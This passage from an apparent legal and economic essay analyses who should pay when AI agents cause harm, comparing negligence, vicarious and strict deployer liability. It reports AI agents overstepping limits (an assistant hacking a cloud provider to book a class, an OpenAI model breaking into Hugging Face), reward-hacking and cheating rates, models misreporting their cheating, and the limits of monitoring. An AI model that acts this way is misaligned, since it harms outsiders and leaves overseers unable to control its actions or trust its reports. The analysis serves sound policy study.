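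The scope test is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit AI-held wealth. People would most want the deployer to have been cautious when an agent gathers money or computing power for goals nobody gave it, but that is also when the deployer can best argue that the agent was acting outside its job. The approach in *Bushey* would help, because a court could ask whether strange behaviour is a normal risk of using such agents, without having to discover the agent's purpose. Strict deployer liability avoids the problem because it has no scope test.

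### Employee or contractor?

Lior says that an AI agent meets most of the traditional tests for an employee, because its principal chooses its tasks and directs its work. But customers also choose the tasks of independent contractors. The manufacturer, for instance, set its treasury agent's goals and left the methods to the agent. If a human treasury consultant had worked on those terms, the manufacturer might not have been liable for his torts.

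If a court accepted this comparison, it would reward deployers for supervising less, because a less supervised agent would look more like a contractor and its deployer would have to pay less. The best answer is that the *Restatement* requires only a right to control. The manufacturer could have dictated every trade, and it kept that right even though it chose not to use it. The law also lets customers off partly because the victim can usually sue the contractor's own business, and an AI agent has no such business.

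### What counts as the agent's tort?

Respondeat superior makes a principal liable for a tort that its agent committed, so there has to be a tort. Because software can't owe damages, Lior accepts that the principal's liability is primary rather than vicarious in the strict sense, but thinks this makes no difference to the victim. Someone still has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. If the manufacturer's agent sells a lot of bonds and the price falls, other bondholders lose money, but nobody thinks the manufacturer should compensate them.

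The obvious test is whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. Ramakrishnan thinks this works reasonably well for deliberate wrongs. An agent that hires a hitman to achieve a goal has an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

Negligence is harder to judge. A court could compare an AI system's error rate with that of human professionals, but if nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, the model will meet the professional standard even when it is wrong. For general-purpose agents, there may be no sensible comparison. If an AI assistant that runs a house accidentally burns it down, it isn't clear whether a court should compare it with a butler, an electrician, or other assistants built on the same model.

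The tort limb could avoid this by making the deployer pay for any physical damage the agent causes, but for financial losses only if a human who did the same thing would have committed fraud or some other recognised wrong. Borderline cases would still be disputed, but the deployer would have to compensate the owner of the burnt house next door and not the bondholders. The rule would also go further than employers' liability, since an employer doesn't pay for an accident that no reasonable employee could have avoided.

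### The case for requiring fault

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that today's AI systems don't have intentions as people do, a different view from Ramakrishnan's. Many legal rules depend on intention, so a company might escape them by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI agents, and the people who design and use them, by objective standards of behaviour, so that a company wouldn't owe less care because it replaced a human agent with an AI one. They favour negligence because courts can adapt it to new problems.

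Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, with qualifications, and writes mainly about developers. He thinks courts should examine what the company did, because asking whether the model behaved reasonably produces arbitrary results. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The model might count as negligent if it made this up, but reasonable if it relied on a bad database from its developer. In the second case, the developer would escape vicarious liability even though it supplied the database. Under negligence law, a court can examine the developer's own mistake directly.

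His other main argument is that developers of powerful models don't get paid for all the benefits their models bring. A model that finds security flaws might help thousands of companies fix them. If its developer has to pay for every misuse but collects only a fraction of the benefits, it may withhold a model that the public would be better off having. A negligence rule lets a court take those wider benefits into account.

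This argument seems much weaker for the deployers who matter most for AI-held wealth. A manufacturer that lets an agent manage $40 million keeps most of what the agent earns, so strangers get few benefits that could justify leaving them with the losses. The argument may be stronger for a hospital that deploys a diagnostic agent, or a charity that uses an agent to find people who need help.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has a large gap, which he calls a remedial black hole. Courts generally don't recognise a duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. He imagines that a parrot trained by a famous stock trader escapes and starts making clever-sounding predictions about the markets. Someone who trades on its advice and loses money can't sue the owner for negligence, even if the owner's carelessness let it escape. On existing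 doctrine, people defrauded by a model that a developer carelessly released can't sue the developer for negligence either. Vicarious liability would largely fill this gap, which he concedes is a real advantage.

The gap matters especially here because an agent that manages money will mostly cause financial losses, for example by misleading investors, rather than physical injuries. Unless courts change it, negligence law therefore gives victims the least protection against the kind of agent that could accumulate wealth.

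Ramakrishnan suggests two changes. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. And if a model plainly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Courts could extend both ideas to deployers. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability, but deployers who proved they had taken every sensible precaution would still not be liable.

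### Strict for developers, flexible for deployers

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes that developers be strictly liable for most of the harm their agents cause, because they can improve the agents and explain their limits. Deployers would be liable only for carelessness, but the more they knew, the more care the law would expect. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool would face something close to strict liability if the developer had told the doctor exactly when it fails. Someone who rides in a semi-autonomous car can't anticipate everything that might go wrong, so the law would expect less of them.

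Much of Herbosch's reasoning supports strict liability for deployers too. A cyclist hit by the car didn't choose to rely on AI and couldn't have protected herself by being more careful about it. He says the developer and the deployer should bear the loss, not such victims. But he exempts deployers from strict liability because he finds it too inflexible for people whose knowledge and choices vary so much.

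Under Herbosch's sliding scale, the more complex the agent, the less its deployer can know about what it will do, and the lower the standard he has to meet. The agents that people would trust with a company treasury are among the most complex, so their deployers would face some of the lowest standards. A court could respond that it is careless to hand $40 million to an agent one doesn't understand. If courts reasoned that way consistently, Herbosch's rule and strict deployer liability would often give the same result for companies, and would differ mainly for consumers.

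Even a demanding negligence standard leaves some victims uncompensated. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is required only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In the earlier example, a reviewer would cost the manufacturer $80,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of $100,000, so a manufacturer that didn't hire one would be negligent. If the reviewer cost $120,000, the manufacturer would not be negligent for going without one, and the victims would bear the whole loss. Under strict deployer liability, the manufacturer would pay for the harm in both cases.

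### Alice and the midnight class

IMDA brought together more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry to discuss a hypothetical case. Alice uses an AI assistant that a company provides, and keeps her card details in a document on a cloud company's servers. She has told the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or important. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but at midnight the cloud service is down for maintenance. The assistant reasons that it would normally ask her, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the cloud company's servers. The hack causes further disruption and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

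The group found it hard to say who would be liable in negligence. The assistant's provider may not have had a close enough relationship with the cloud company or its customers to owe them a duty of care. The hack may also have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that anyone could expect her to watch the assistant constantly. Lawyers also disagreed about foreseeability. Negligence law requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Some thought a hack was too extreme an escalation from booking a class to be foreseeable. Others replied that people know agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who uses one accepts the risk.

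The group was also divided on strict liability. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them work out which of several companies was at fault. One version would let a victim claim against any member of a defined group, whose members would then argue over their shares. Critics worried about unlimited liability for harm that could spread widely, and about treating companies that had tested their agents carefully the same as companies that hadn't. Supporters replied that careful companies had still chosen to deploy something unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping damages and limiting strict liability to high-risk uses.

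Respondeat superior gives a clearer, if uncomfortable, answer than negligence does. The assistant hacked the servers to do what Alice had asked, so a court that treated it as her employee would probably find that it acted within the scope of its employment. Strict deployer liability also makes her pay, and she could lose her house because she wanted to take a class. The case against the rule is strongest here because Alice gave sensible instructions and had no practical way to enforce them.

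Supporters can point out that the people whose identities were stolen did even less to cause the loss than Alice did. That is a reason for someone other than the victims to pay, but the company that built the assistant looks like a better candidate than Alice. A rule limited to businesses, or to agents that control more than a certain sum, would avoid this problem and still cover most of the money that matters for AI-held wealth.

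### The law in December 2026

No major legal system considered here has adopted strict deployer liability. Herbosch finds that deployers face only negligence claims under existing American law. Legislatures that have gone further have focused on developers or still require fault.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system, including deployers, from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't create a new claim. The victim still has to prove negligence or something else that the law already recognises, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

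The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It applies to makers, importers and some sellers, but to a company that uses an agent only if the company substantially modifies the agent and supplies it to others. The directive also excludes most of the losses a financial agent would cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for things used professionally.

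The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered deployers. It kept the requirement of fault but let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This liability wouldn't depend on intention, but it could still depend on carelessness.

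| | Status | Whom it reaches | Is fault needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | In force | Developers and deployers | Yes |
| **California's AB 316** | In force | Developers, modifiers and users | Depends on the underlying claim |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Makers, importers and some sellers | No, but the product must be defective |
| **EU AI Liability Directive** | Withdrawn | Developers and deployers | Yes, with easier proof of causation |
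| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Developers | Intention no, carelessness possibly |
| **Strict deployer liability** | Proposal | Deployers | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A similar case occurred in July 2026, two months after IMDA published its hypothetical. During a test, an OpenAI model carried out the break-in at Hugging Face that later prompted the LessWrong proposal. OpenAI had built the model and set it to work, so it was both the developer and the deployer.

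If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care to contain the model. OpenAI might reply that nobody knew about the security flaws the model used, but a company that tests a capable model has reason to expect that it may find unknown flaws, and the relevant precaution is to keep it away from other people's computers during the test. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help Hugging Face, because he would let a jury infer carelessness from behaviour such as breaking into another company's systems. Hugging Face might still have trouble recovering the cost of investigating the break-in if a court regarded that cost as purely financial loss.

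A claim that requires intention would face the problem Ayres and Balkin describe. America's federal computer-crime statute lets some hacking victims sue, but only if the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. OpenAI intended to run a test, so unless a court attributed the model's aims to the company, it might find that nobody had the necessary intention.

Product liability would be of little use to Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't sold the model to anyone for this test, and Ramakrishnan points out that product liability generally doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its own models. The new European directive wouldn't help either, since it compensates only individuals and Hugging Face is a company. In a California court, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the model had acted on its own, but Hugging Face would still need a legal basis for suing.

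Under respondeat superior, OpenAI's liability would depend on why the model broke in. If the model was trying to do well in the test, it was doing what OpenAI had asked by means OpenAI didn't want, much like the driver who speeds. If it was pursuing something unrelated, OpenAI could argue that the model had acted outside the scope of its job. That argument would fail on Lior's view but might succeed on Yao's. Under strict deployer liability, OpenAI would pay for the damage whatever the reason for the break-in.

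The incident is an easy case in one respect, because the same company had built the model and chosen the task, and it could afford to pay. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's treasury agent, running on a model rented from OpenAI, had broken into a bank's computers to see which bonds the bank was about to buy. The manufacturer could say that it had used a reputable product and had no reason to expect a break-in. If a jury agreed, the bank's negligence claim would fail. The bank might then sue OpenAI, which would say that it had neither set the task nor given the agent access to anyone's money. Strict deployer liability would make the manufacturer liable without requiring the bank to win either argument.

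## Would full liability make deployers supervise their agents or withhold assets?

A manufacturer that has to pay for any harm its treasury agent causes can supervise the agent, give it less money to manage, or change nothing and pay when something goes wrong. The standard economic model of accidents suggests that strict liability would lead deployers to supervise their agents a good deal while the agents are unreliable, and much less once they improve.

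### Taking care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model. Let x be what a deployer spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident when he spends that much, and h the harm an accident would do. Spending more lowers the chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Precautions and accidents together cost society

*x + p(x)h*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. Some accidents usually remain at that level. In an example from Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, an accident does 100 of harm and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, because going further costs another 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm.

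Under strict liability, the deployer pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it is in his own interest to choose the best level of care. Under negligence, he pays for the harm only if he took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, he will take exactly that much, because less would expose him to damages and more would gain him nothing. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same level of care.

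A court applying negligence needs to know what precautions the deployer took and how much other precautions would have helped. Under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. Shavell's example of care that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. A court would have the same difficulty with a finance director who approves an agent's payments, because the firm can prove that he clicked "approve" but not that he read anything. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to make sure that somebody reads the payments, instead of just collecting approvals to defend itself against a negligence claim.

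### Deciding how much to delegate

Shavell distinguishes care from activity level, which is how much of a risky thing someone does. A driver chooses his speed, but also how many miles to drive. If he does the risky thing z times and gets a benefit of b(z), society wants the largest possible value of

*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*

Under strict liability he bears every cost in this formula, so he stops when doing the activity once more would bring him less than the extra care and expected harm would cost. Under negligence, a careful person doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so he counts only the cost of care and does too much of the activity. The excess is largest for activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful. Courts could in principle treat excessive driving as negligent, but they would have to work out how many miles each driver ought to drive.

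A deployer's activity level includes how many accounts he connects to an agent and how much money he leaves in them, so liability affects AI-held wealth more directly through activity level than through care. Strict liability affects how carefully he delegates, as negligence liability does, but it also makes delegating itself more expensive.

Under strict liability, victims who can also influence the risk have little reason to protect themselves if they expect full compensation. Courts can refuse damages to careless victims, but careful victims may still expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can get both sides' activity levels right. The problem matters little for a bystander who has never heard of the treasury agent, but more for firms whose own agents trade with it all day.

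### Why charge the deployer?

In Shavell's basic model, the person who causes the accident also chooses the precautions, whereas an employer or a deployer pays for harm caused by someone or something else. An employer and an employee could divide the damages between themselves by contract. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, finds that holding the employer liable still makes a difference if such contracts are expensive to make and enforce, or if the employee couldn't pay a judgment in full. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, makes the standard case for vicarious liability on much the same grounds.

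When only the employee is liable and he can't pay the full judgment, his and his employer's expected profit rises by the unpaid part multiplied by the probability of the judgment. The employee takes too little care, since he has little to lose. The business also grows too large, because its prices don't cover the harm it does. An AI agent is an extreme case, since it can't pay anything.

According to Sykes, employer liability works best when the employer can cheaply observe what employees do. The employer can then give instructions and dismiss anyone who ignores them. An employer who sees only the accidents has to offer bonuses for avoiding them or impose penalties for causing them. Penalties don't work well on people with no money, and bonuses large enough to change behavior may cost more than the work is worth.

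Bonuses and penalties are even less useful with AI agents. Kolt points out that money doesn't motivate software unless someone designs it to, and that doing so could create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. He adds that many failures by AI agents come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix. A deployer therefore has to rely on monitoring, restricting, or replacing the agent. Deployers do have one advantage over employers, because software can record every action it takes.

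### A supervisor for $60,000

Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm to outsiders, and a supervisor who costs $60,000 a year cuts that chance to 0.5%. The reviewer in the earlier treasury example prevented every such loss, but a real supervisor would miss some.

| | Cost of supervision | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No supervision** | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
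| **Supervision** | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |

Under strict liability, the manufacturer supervises the agent because its expected cost is $85,000 with supervision and $100,000 without. Under negligence, its choice depends on how it expects courts to rule. If courts don't consider unsupervised use careless, the manufacturer won't owe damages for it, so it saves the $60,000 and leaves the agent unsupervised. If courts apply Learned Hand's formula accurately, they will find unsupervised use careless, because $60,000 of supervision would prevent $75,000 of expected harm. The manufacturer will then supervise under negligence as well.

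Even then, the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to use the agent. Suppose that, before these costs, the agent is worth $70,000 a year more to the manufacturer than the employee who would otherwise do the job. Under negligence, the manufacturer pays $60,000 for supervision and gains $10,000, while outsiders bear the remaining $25,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would bear both amounts, $85,000 in total, so it keeps the employee.

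An advantage of $70,000 is small for a treasury of $40 million, though. If the agent earned one percentage point more than the employee, it would bring in an extra $400,000 a year, and the manufacturer would use it under either rule. Strict liability would then make the manufacturer supervise the agent rather than withhold the money. It seems likely to keep assets from agents mainly where an agent is only slightly better than the alternative.

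These calculations assume that the deployer can pay the $5 million and is risk-neutral, meaning he treats a 2% chance of losing $5 million the same as a sure loss of $100,000. A family firm that such a judgment would ruin might pay much more than $100,000 to avoid the risk. A deployer who can't pay has less to fear from liability, so companies without assets threaten the whole scheme.

### What happens when agents improve

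If both risks fall to a quarter of their previous levels, an unsupervised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing the harm and costs the manufacturer $25,000 a year in expected damages. Supervision cuts the chance to 0.125% and expected damages to $6,250. Adding the supervisor's $60,000 brings the total to $66,250, so the manufacturer stops supervising.

Supervision would stop well before the risks fell that far. It originally prevented $75,000 of expected harm at a cost of $60,000, so it would no longer pay for itself once both risks fell by more than a fifth. Lower risks would also make the agent cheaper to use. If they fell to a quarter of their original level, the manufacturer that kept its employee because the agent was worth only $70,000 more would replace him with the agent, and nobody would review the agent's decisions.

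In accident economics this is the right result, since society shouldn't spend $60,000 to prevent $18,750 of harm. The formula measures only harm to outsiders, so an agent that makes its deployer rich without hurting anyone adds nothing to h. If agents keep getting more reliable, strict liability would therefore give deployers only a temporary reason to supervise them, and the supervision would end just as people became willing to trust agents with more money.

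A larger possible harm could offset the smaller risk. Supervision pays for itself again at a quarter of the original risk if an accident would do more than $16 million of harm. Agents with access to more money may be able to do that much, for example by borrowing heavily or defrauding many customers at once. But harm to outsiders doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the money. An agent that invests $400 million badly mostly loses its deployer's money, which the deployer has a reason to prevent under any liability rule.

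### How often agents misbehave

Nobody knows the value of p for an agent in a company treasury. The closest public measurements come from tests of reward hacking, where an agent passes the checks on its work without properly doing the job. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

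The full range in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is much wider, with the worst rate nearly 80 times the best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If accidents followed the same pattern, choosing the right model could reduce risk far more than hiring the supervisor in the example, who cuts it to a quarter.

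But the test rates can't replace the 2% in the example. They are percentages of runs in scenarios designed to detect cheating, while a liability rate would be the chance of a successful claim in a year of ordinary work. A treasury agent might do thousands of tasks a year, most with little opportunity to cheat. The estimates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%.

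Most misbehaviour wouldn't lead to a claim either. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. If both teams work for the deployer, there is no outsider to bring a claim. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage, 38.1% as causing recoverable losses, and only 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of severe incidents could be even lower.

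The reported rate of cheating also depends heavily on how researchers count it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits cited in the paper found it in 3.4% of successful attempts and in 0.3% of all logs.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% copied the teammate when its cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that scores very well when tested alone might therefore do much worse in a market full of other firms' agents.

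More capable agents won't necessarily be more reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute thinks how developers train a model matters more. It also warns that a more capable model may do more damage when it cheats, even if it cheats no more often. In the accident model, h could rise while p stays the same, which would strengthen the case for supervision.

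### Could liability discourage monitoring?

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that strict vicarious liability can have perverse effects. It gives firms the right incentive to take preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding. It works less well for policing measures, which make the authorities more likely to catch the wrongdoer, because monitoring employees, investigating them and reporting the findings also helps others to sue or prosecute the firm.

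Suppose supervision costs $30,000 instead of $60,000, and victims could trace only half of all accidents to the agent without the supervisor's records. Leaving the agent unsupervised then costs the manufacturer $50,000 a year in expected damages. If supervision created no evidence, its cost plus the remaining expected damages would be $42,500, and the manufacturer would buy it. But if the records let every victim trace the harm, the total rises to $55,000, and the manufacturer would save money by leaving the agent unsupervised.

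This seems to contradict the LessWrong commenter who expected strict liability to make companies more willing to study their models' risks, but both arguments can be right. Strict liability makes evidence of carelessness irrelevant, but a victim still has to prove whose agent caused the harm. A deployer has little hope of hiding its link to an agent that works through a named bank account. Paying from an anonymous crypto wallet makes the link much easier to hide, which gives the deployer more reason to keep no records.

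The objection is also weaker for AI agents than for employees. Policing deters employees because they fear punishment, but an AI agent has no salary or freedom to lose. The most useful supervision therefore stops a bad payment before it goes out. Arlen and Kraakman would class this mostly as prevention, which strict liability encourages. Reviewing logs afterwards is closer to policing, so the objection still applies to it.

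Arlen and Kraakman propose combining strict liability with duties to monitor and report. A firm would owe the harm divided by the probability of detection even if it fulfilled those duties, and a higher penalty if it neglected them. American sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes since 1991, although Arlen and Kraakman think the reductions are badly designed.

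The law could require deployers of AI agents to keep logs, with double damages for those who don't. In the example, leaving the agent unsupervised would then cost $100,000 a year, because victims who traced half the accidents would collect twice as much for each one. The manufacturer would choose supervision at $55,000. Arlen and Kraakman were mainly concerned with deliberate wrongdoing, and they caution that damages in private lawsuits must also avoid encouraging frivolous claims. A fine paid to the state would not give victims that incentive.

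### Can anyone watch an agent that fast?

Kolt has doubts about monitoring AI agents not only because they are fast, but also because they may do things nobody expected and because some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, involve decisions that are hard to judge. He also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find something circular in asking humans to check systems built to outperform them. If a supervisor has to redo all the agent's work, the deployer has no reason to use the agent.

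Supervisors can, however, review only the most important actions and leave the rest to software. A treasury agent may make thousands of small payments, but it probably takes out few large loans, and a person can review those. Before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A simple program could have raised an alarm at the first message, even though no person could have read them all as they appeared.

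*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the research group METR, supports the view that monitoring could work. In 25 of its cases, an agent both exceeded its instructions and behaved deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that successfully hid what it did might not appear in the collection. Catching an agent afterwards also doesn't recover money it has already sent.

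Monitoring has to examine what the agent does, not just what it reports. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Even if supervision were impossible, strict liability could still affect behaviour, because the deployer would have to choose between paying $100,000 a year in expected damages and not using the agent. Under a negligence rule, the deployer wouldn't face that choice, because a court can't call someone careless for failing to take a precaution that doesn't exist. But the manufacturer that expects an extra $400,000 from its agent would pay the $100,000 and leave the treasury under AI control.

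Automated monitoring creates a different problem for anyone who wants people to control the money, because it could replace human supervisors. Kolt regards AI monitors as promising but risky, because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Suppose an AI monitor costs $5,000 a year and cuts the risk as much as the human supervisor does. The manufacturer would buy it and dismiss the supervisor. Outsiders would be as safe as before, but one AI system would control the money while another checked it.

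### Buying a better agent

A deployer can also reduce his expected damages by switching to a safer model. Suppose the safer model costs $20,000 more a year and, without supervision, has a 0.5% chance of causing the $5 million of harm. Including expected damages, it costs $45,000, compared with $85,000 for the original agent and its supervisor. The manufacturer saves $40,000, and the risk to outsiders is the same.

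Better instructions may be even cheaper. When Kouremetis told models in detail not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under one of his prompts, so a deployer would have to test the instructions first. But a deployer who pays for every accident has good reason to try them, because they cost almost nothing.

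Supporters of strict liability can reasonably count all this as a success. Deployers would demand safer models, and developers would compete to supply them. Preventing an accident protects people equally well whether a better model or a human supervisor does it.

This objection is much harder to answer, however, if the goal is to limit AI-held wealth. The best reply is that buyers can't yet tell exactly how safe a model is. A cautious treasurer might keep a supervisor until he has seen a few years of real claims, especially if his agent deals with other firms' agents and could pick up unsafe behavior from them. Once he has good evidence that the model is safe, strict liability gives him no reason to keep paying the supervisor.

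## How can a company without assets defeat the rule?

The manufacturer supervises its treasury agent because it could lose $5 million. If a company that owns only $500,000 deploys the agent instead, strict deployer liability still holds it fully responsible for what the agent does, but it can pay no more than $500,000. A backer who keeps his wealth elsewhere can collect the agent's profits and leave most of the risk with strangers.

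### Why a poor deployer takes less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adapts the standard accident model to people who can't pay for all the harm they might do. Let y be the injurer's assets, and suppose they are smaller than the harm h. Society still wants the level of care that minimises *x + p(x)h*. But the injurer can't pay more than y, so if he is risk-neutral he minimises

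*x + p(x)y*

He keeps buying care until another dollar of it would save him less than a dollar in expected payments. Each cut in the chance of an accident lowers society's expected loss in proportion to h but lowers his own only in proportion to y, so he buys too little. If y is small enough, he takes no care at all.

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

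If a company worth $500,000 runs the treasury agent without supervision, its owner faces a 2% chance each year of losing the company, which costs him $10,000 a year on average. With supervision, he pays $60,000 a year and still faces a 0.5% chance of losing the company, for an average total of $62,500. He therefore stops supervising. The expected harm to outsiders is then $100,000 a year, of which they bear $90,000.

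The small company's owner also uses the agent when its expected harm exceeds its benefit. The manufacturer kept its human employee when the agent's advantage was only $70,000 a year. With the same advantage, the small company's owner replaces his employee, because he expects to pay only $10,000 and so gains $60,000. Outsiders lose $90,000, so the net loss is $30,000 a year.

The small company would still take some precautions. The manufacturer would pay up to $75,000 a year to cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, and the small company would pay up to $7,500. The small company wouldn't buy the safer model described earlier, which costs an extra $20,000, but it would buy the $5,000 AI monitor. A poor deployer may therefore still have some oversight, as long as it is automated.

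Shavell also finds that limited assets weaken strict liability more than they weaken negligence, because taking enough care removes liability altogether under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. In the treasury example, supervision saves a strictly liable company 1.5% of its assets on average, which covers the supervisor's $60,000 cost only if the company owns more than $4 million. If courts treat unsupervised use as negligent, supervision saves 2% of its assets, so the company needs only $3 million.

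| Company's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Under $3 million** | No supervision | No supervision |
| **$3 million to $4 million** | No supervision | Supervision |
| **Over $4 million** | Supervision | Supervision |

Negligence has this advantage for only a narrow range of companies, and only if courts can distinguish real supervision from a director merely clicking "approve". Neither negligence nor strict liability works for a company with $500,000.

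Economists have disagreed about whether poor companies take too little care. Shavell assumes that care doesn't use up the assets that a victim could seize. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a company often pays for care with money it would lose in an accident anyway, so the care costs its owner less than it seems to. He concluded that a poor company might take enough care, or even too much. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that sensible owners wouldn't leave spare cash in such a company. They would pay it to themselves as dividends, so every dollar the company spent on care would be a dollar less for them. The dispute hardly matters for the treasury agent, because an accident is so unlikely that Beard's point would make supervision only about $300 a year cheaper.

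### Setting up the intermediary

A backer may keep the $500,000 company poor on purpose. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, so he can form one company to hold his wealth and another to run the agent. The second company, an asset-poor intermediary, rents the model, instructs the agent and puts its own name on the agent's contracts. If the agent causes $5 million of harm, the victims win a judgment against this company, collect a tenth of what they are owed, and can normally take nothing from the backer.

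The backer can then form another company and give it a copy of the same agent. A haulage firm that goes bankrupt loses its lorries, but copying an agent's instructions and records costs almost nothing. The backer may therefore risk little more than the cash in the company's account.

Strict liability makes this arrangement more attractive than negligence does. Under a negligence rule that requires supervision, the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for a supervisor and owes no damages. Moving the agent into the $500,000 company cuts its expected cost to $10,000, saving $50,000. Under strict liability, the manufacturer's cost is $85,000, so the same move saves $75,000. Either saving would pay for a good deal of legal and accounting work.

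The arrangement is awkward, though, for someone who wants an agent to control a lot of wealth, because creditors can take whatever the deploying company owns. Suppose the agent earns a profit of $400,000 a year and the company keeps it all. During the ninth year the company's assets pass $4 million, and supervision becomes worth paying for again. The owner can prevent this by taking the profits out every year, but then the agent no longer controls that money.

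A backer has at least two ways around this problem. One is a management contract, in which the holding company keeps legal title to $40 million and hires the deploying company to manage it. The agent then controls that money while its deployer owns $500,000. Trades made in the holding company's name still bind the holding company, but if the agent breaks into a bank's computers, the holding company can say it merely hired an independent contractor.

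Whether that defence works under strict deployer liability depends on how the statute defines a deployer. If a deployer is someone who sets an agent to work and gives it access to property, each company meets only part of the definition. A statute could instead cover anyone who knowingly lets an agent control their assets, even through another firm. That would include the holding company, but it might also include a pensioner whose fund manager uses AI.

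The other way is a secured loan. The backer lends the deploying company $40 million and takes a charge over everything the company buys. If the company goes bankrupt, a secured lender normally gets paid before the people its agent injured. The company looks rich and its agent controls a large fund, but the victims may find only $500,000 that the backer can't claim first. Courts sometimes move an owner's loans to the back of the queue, so the backer would be safer using an outside lender.

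### Two cabs per company

The classic case on splitting a business into small companies is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), from New York's highest court. A taxi ran over John Walkovszky. The company that owned it had two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which Walkovszky said shared finance, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and were really one business.

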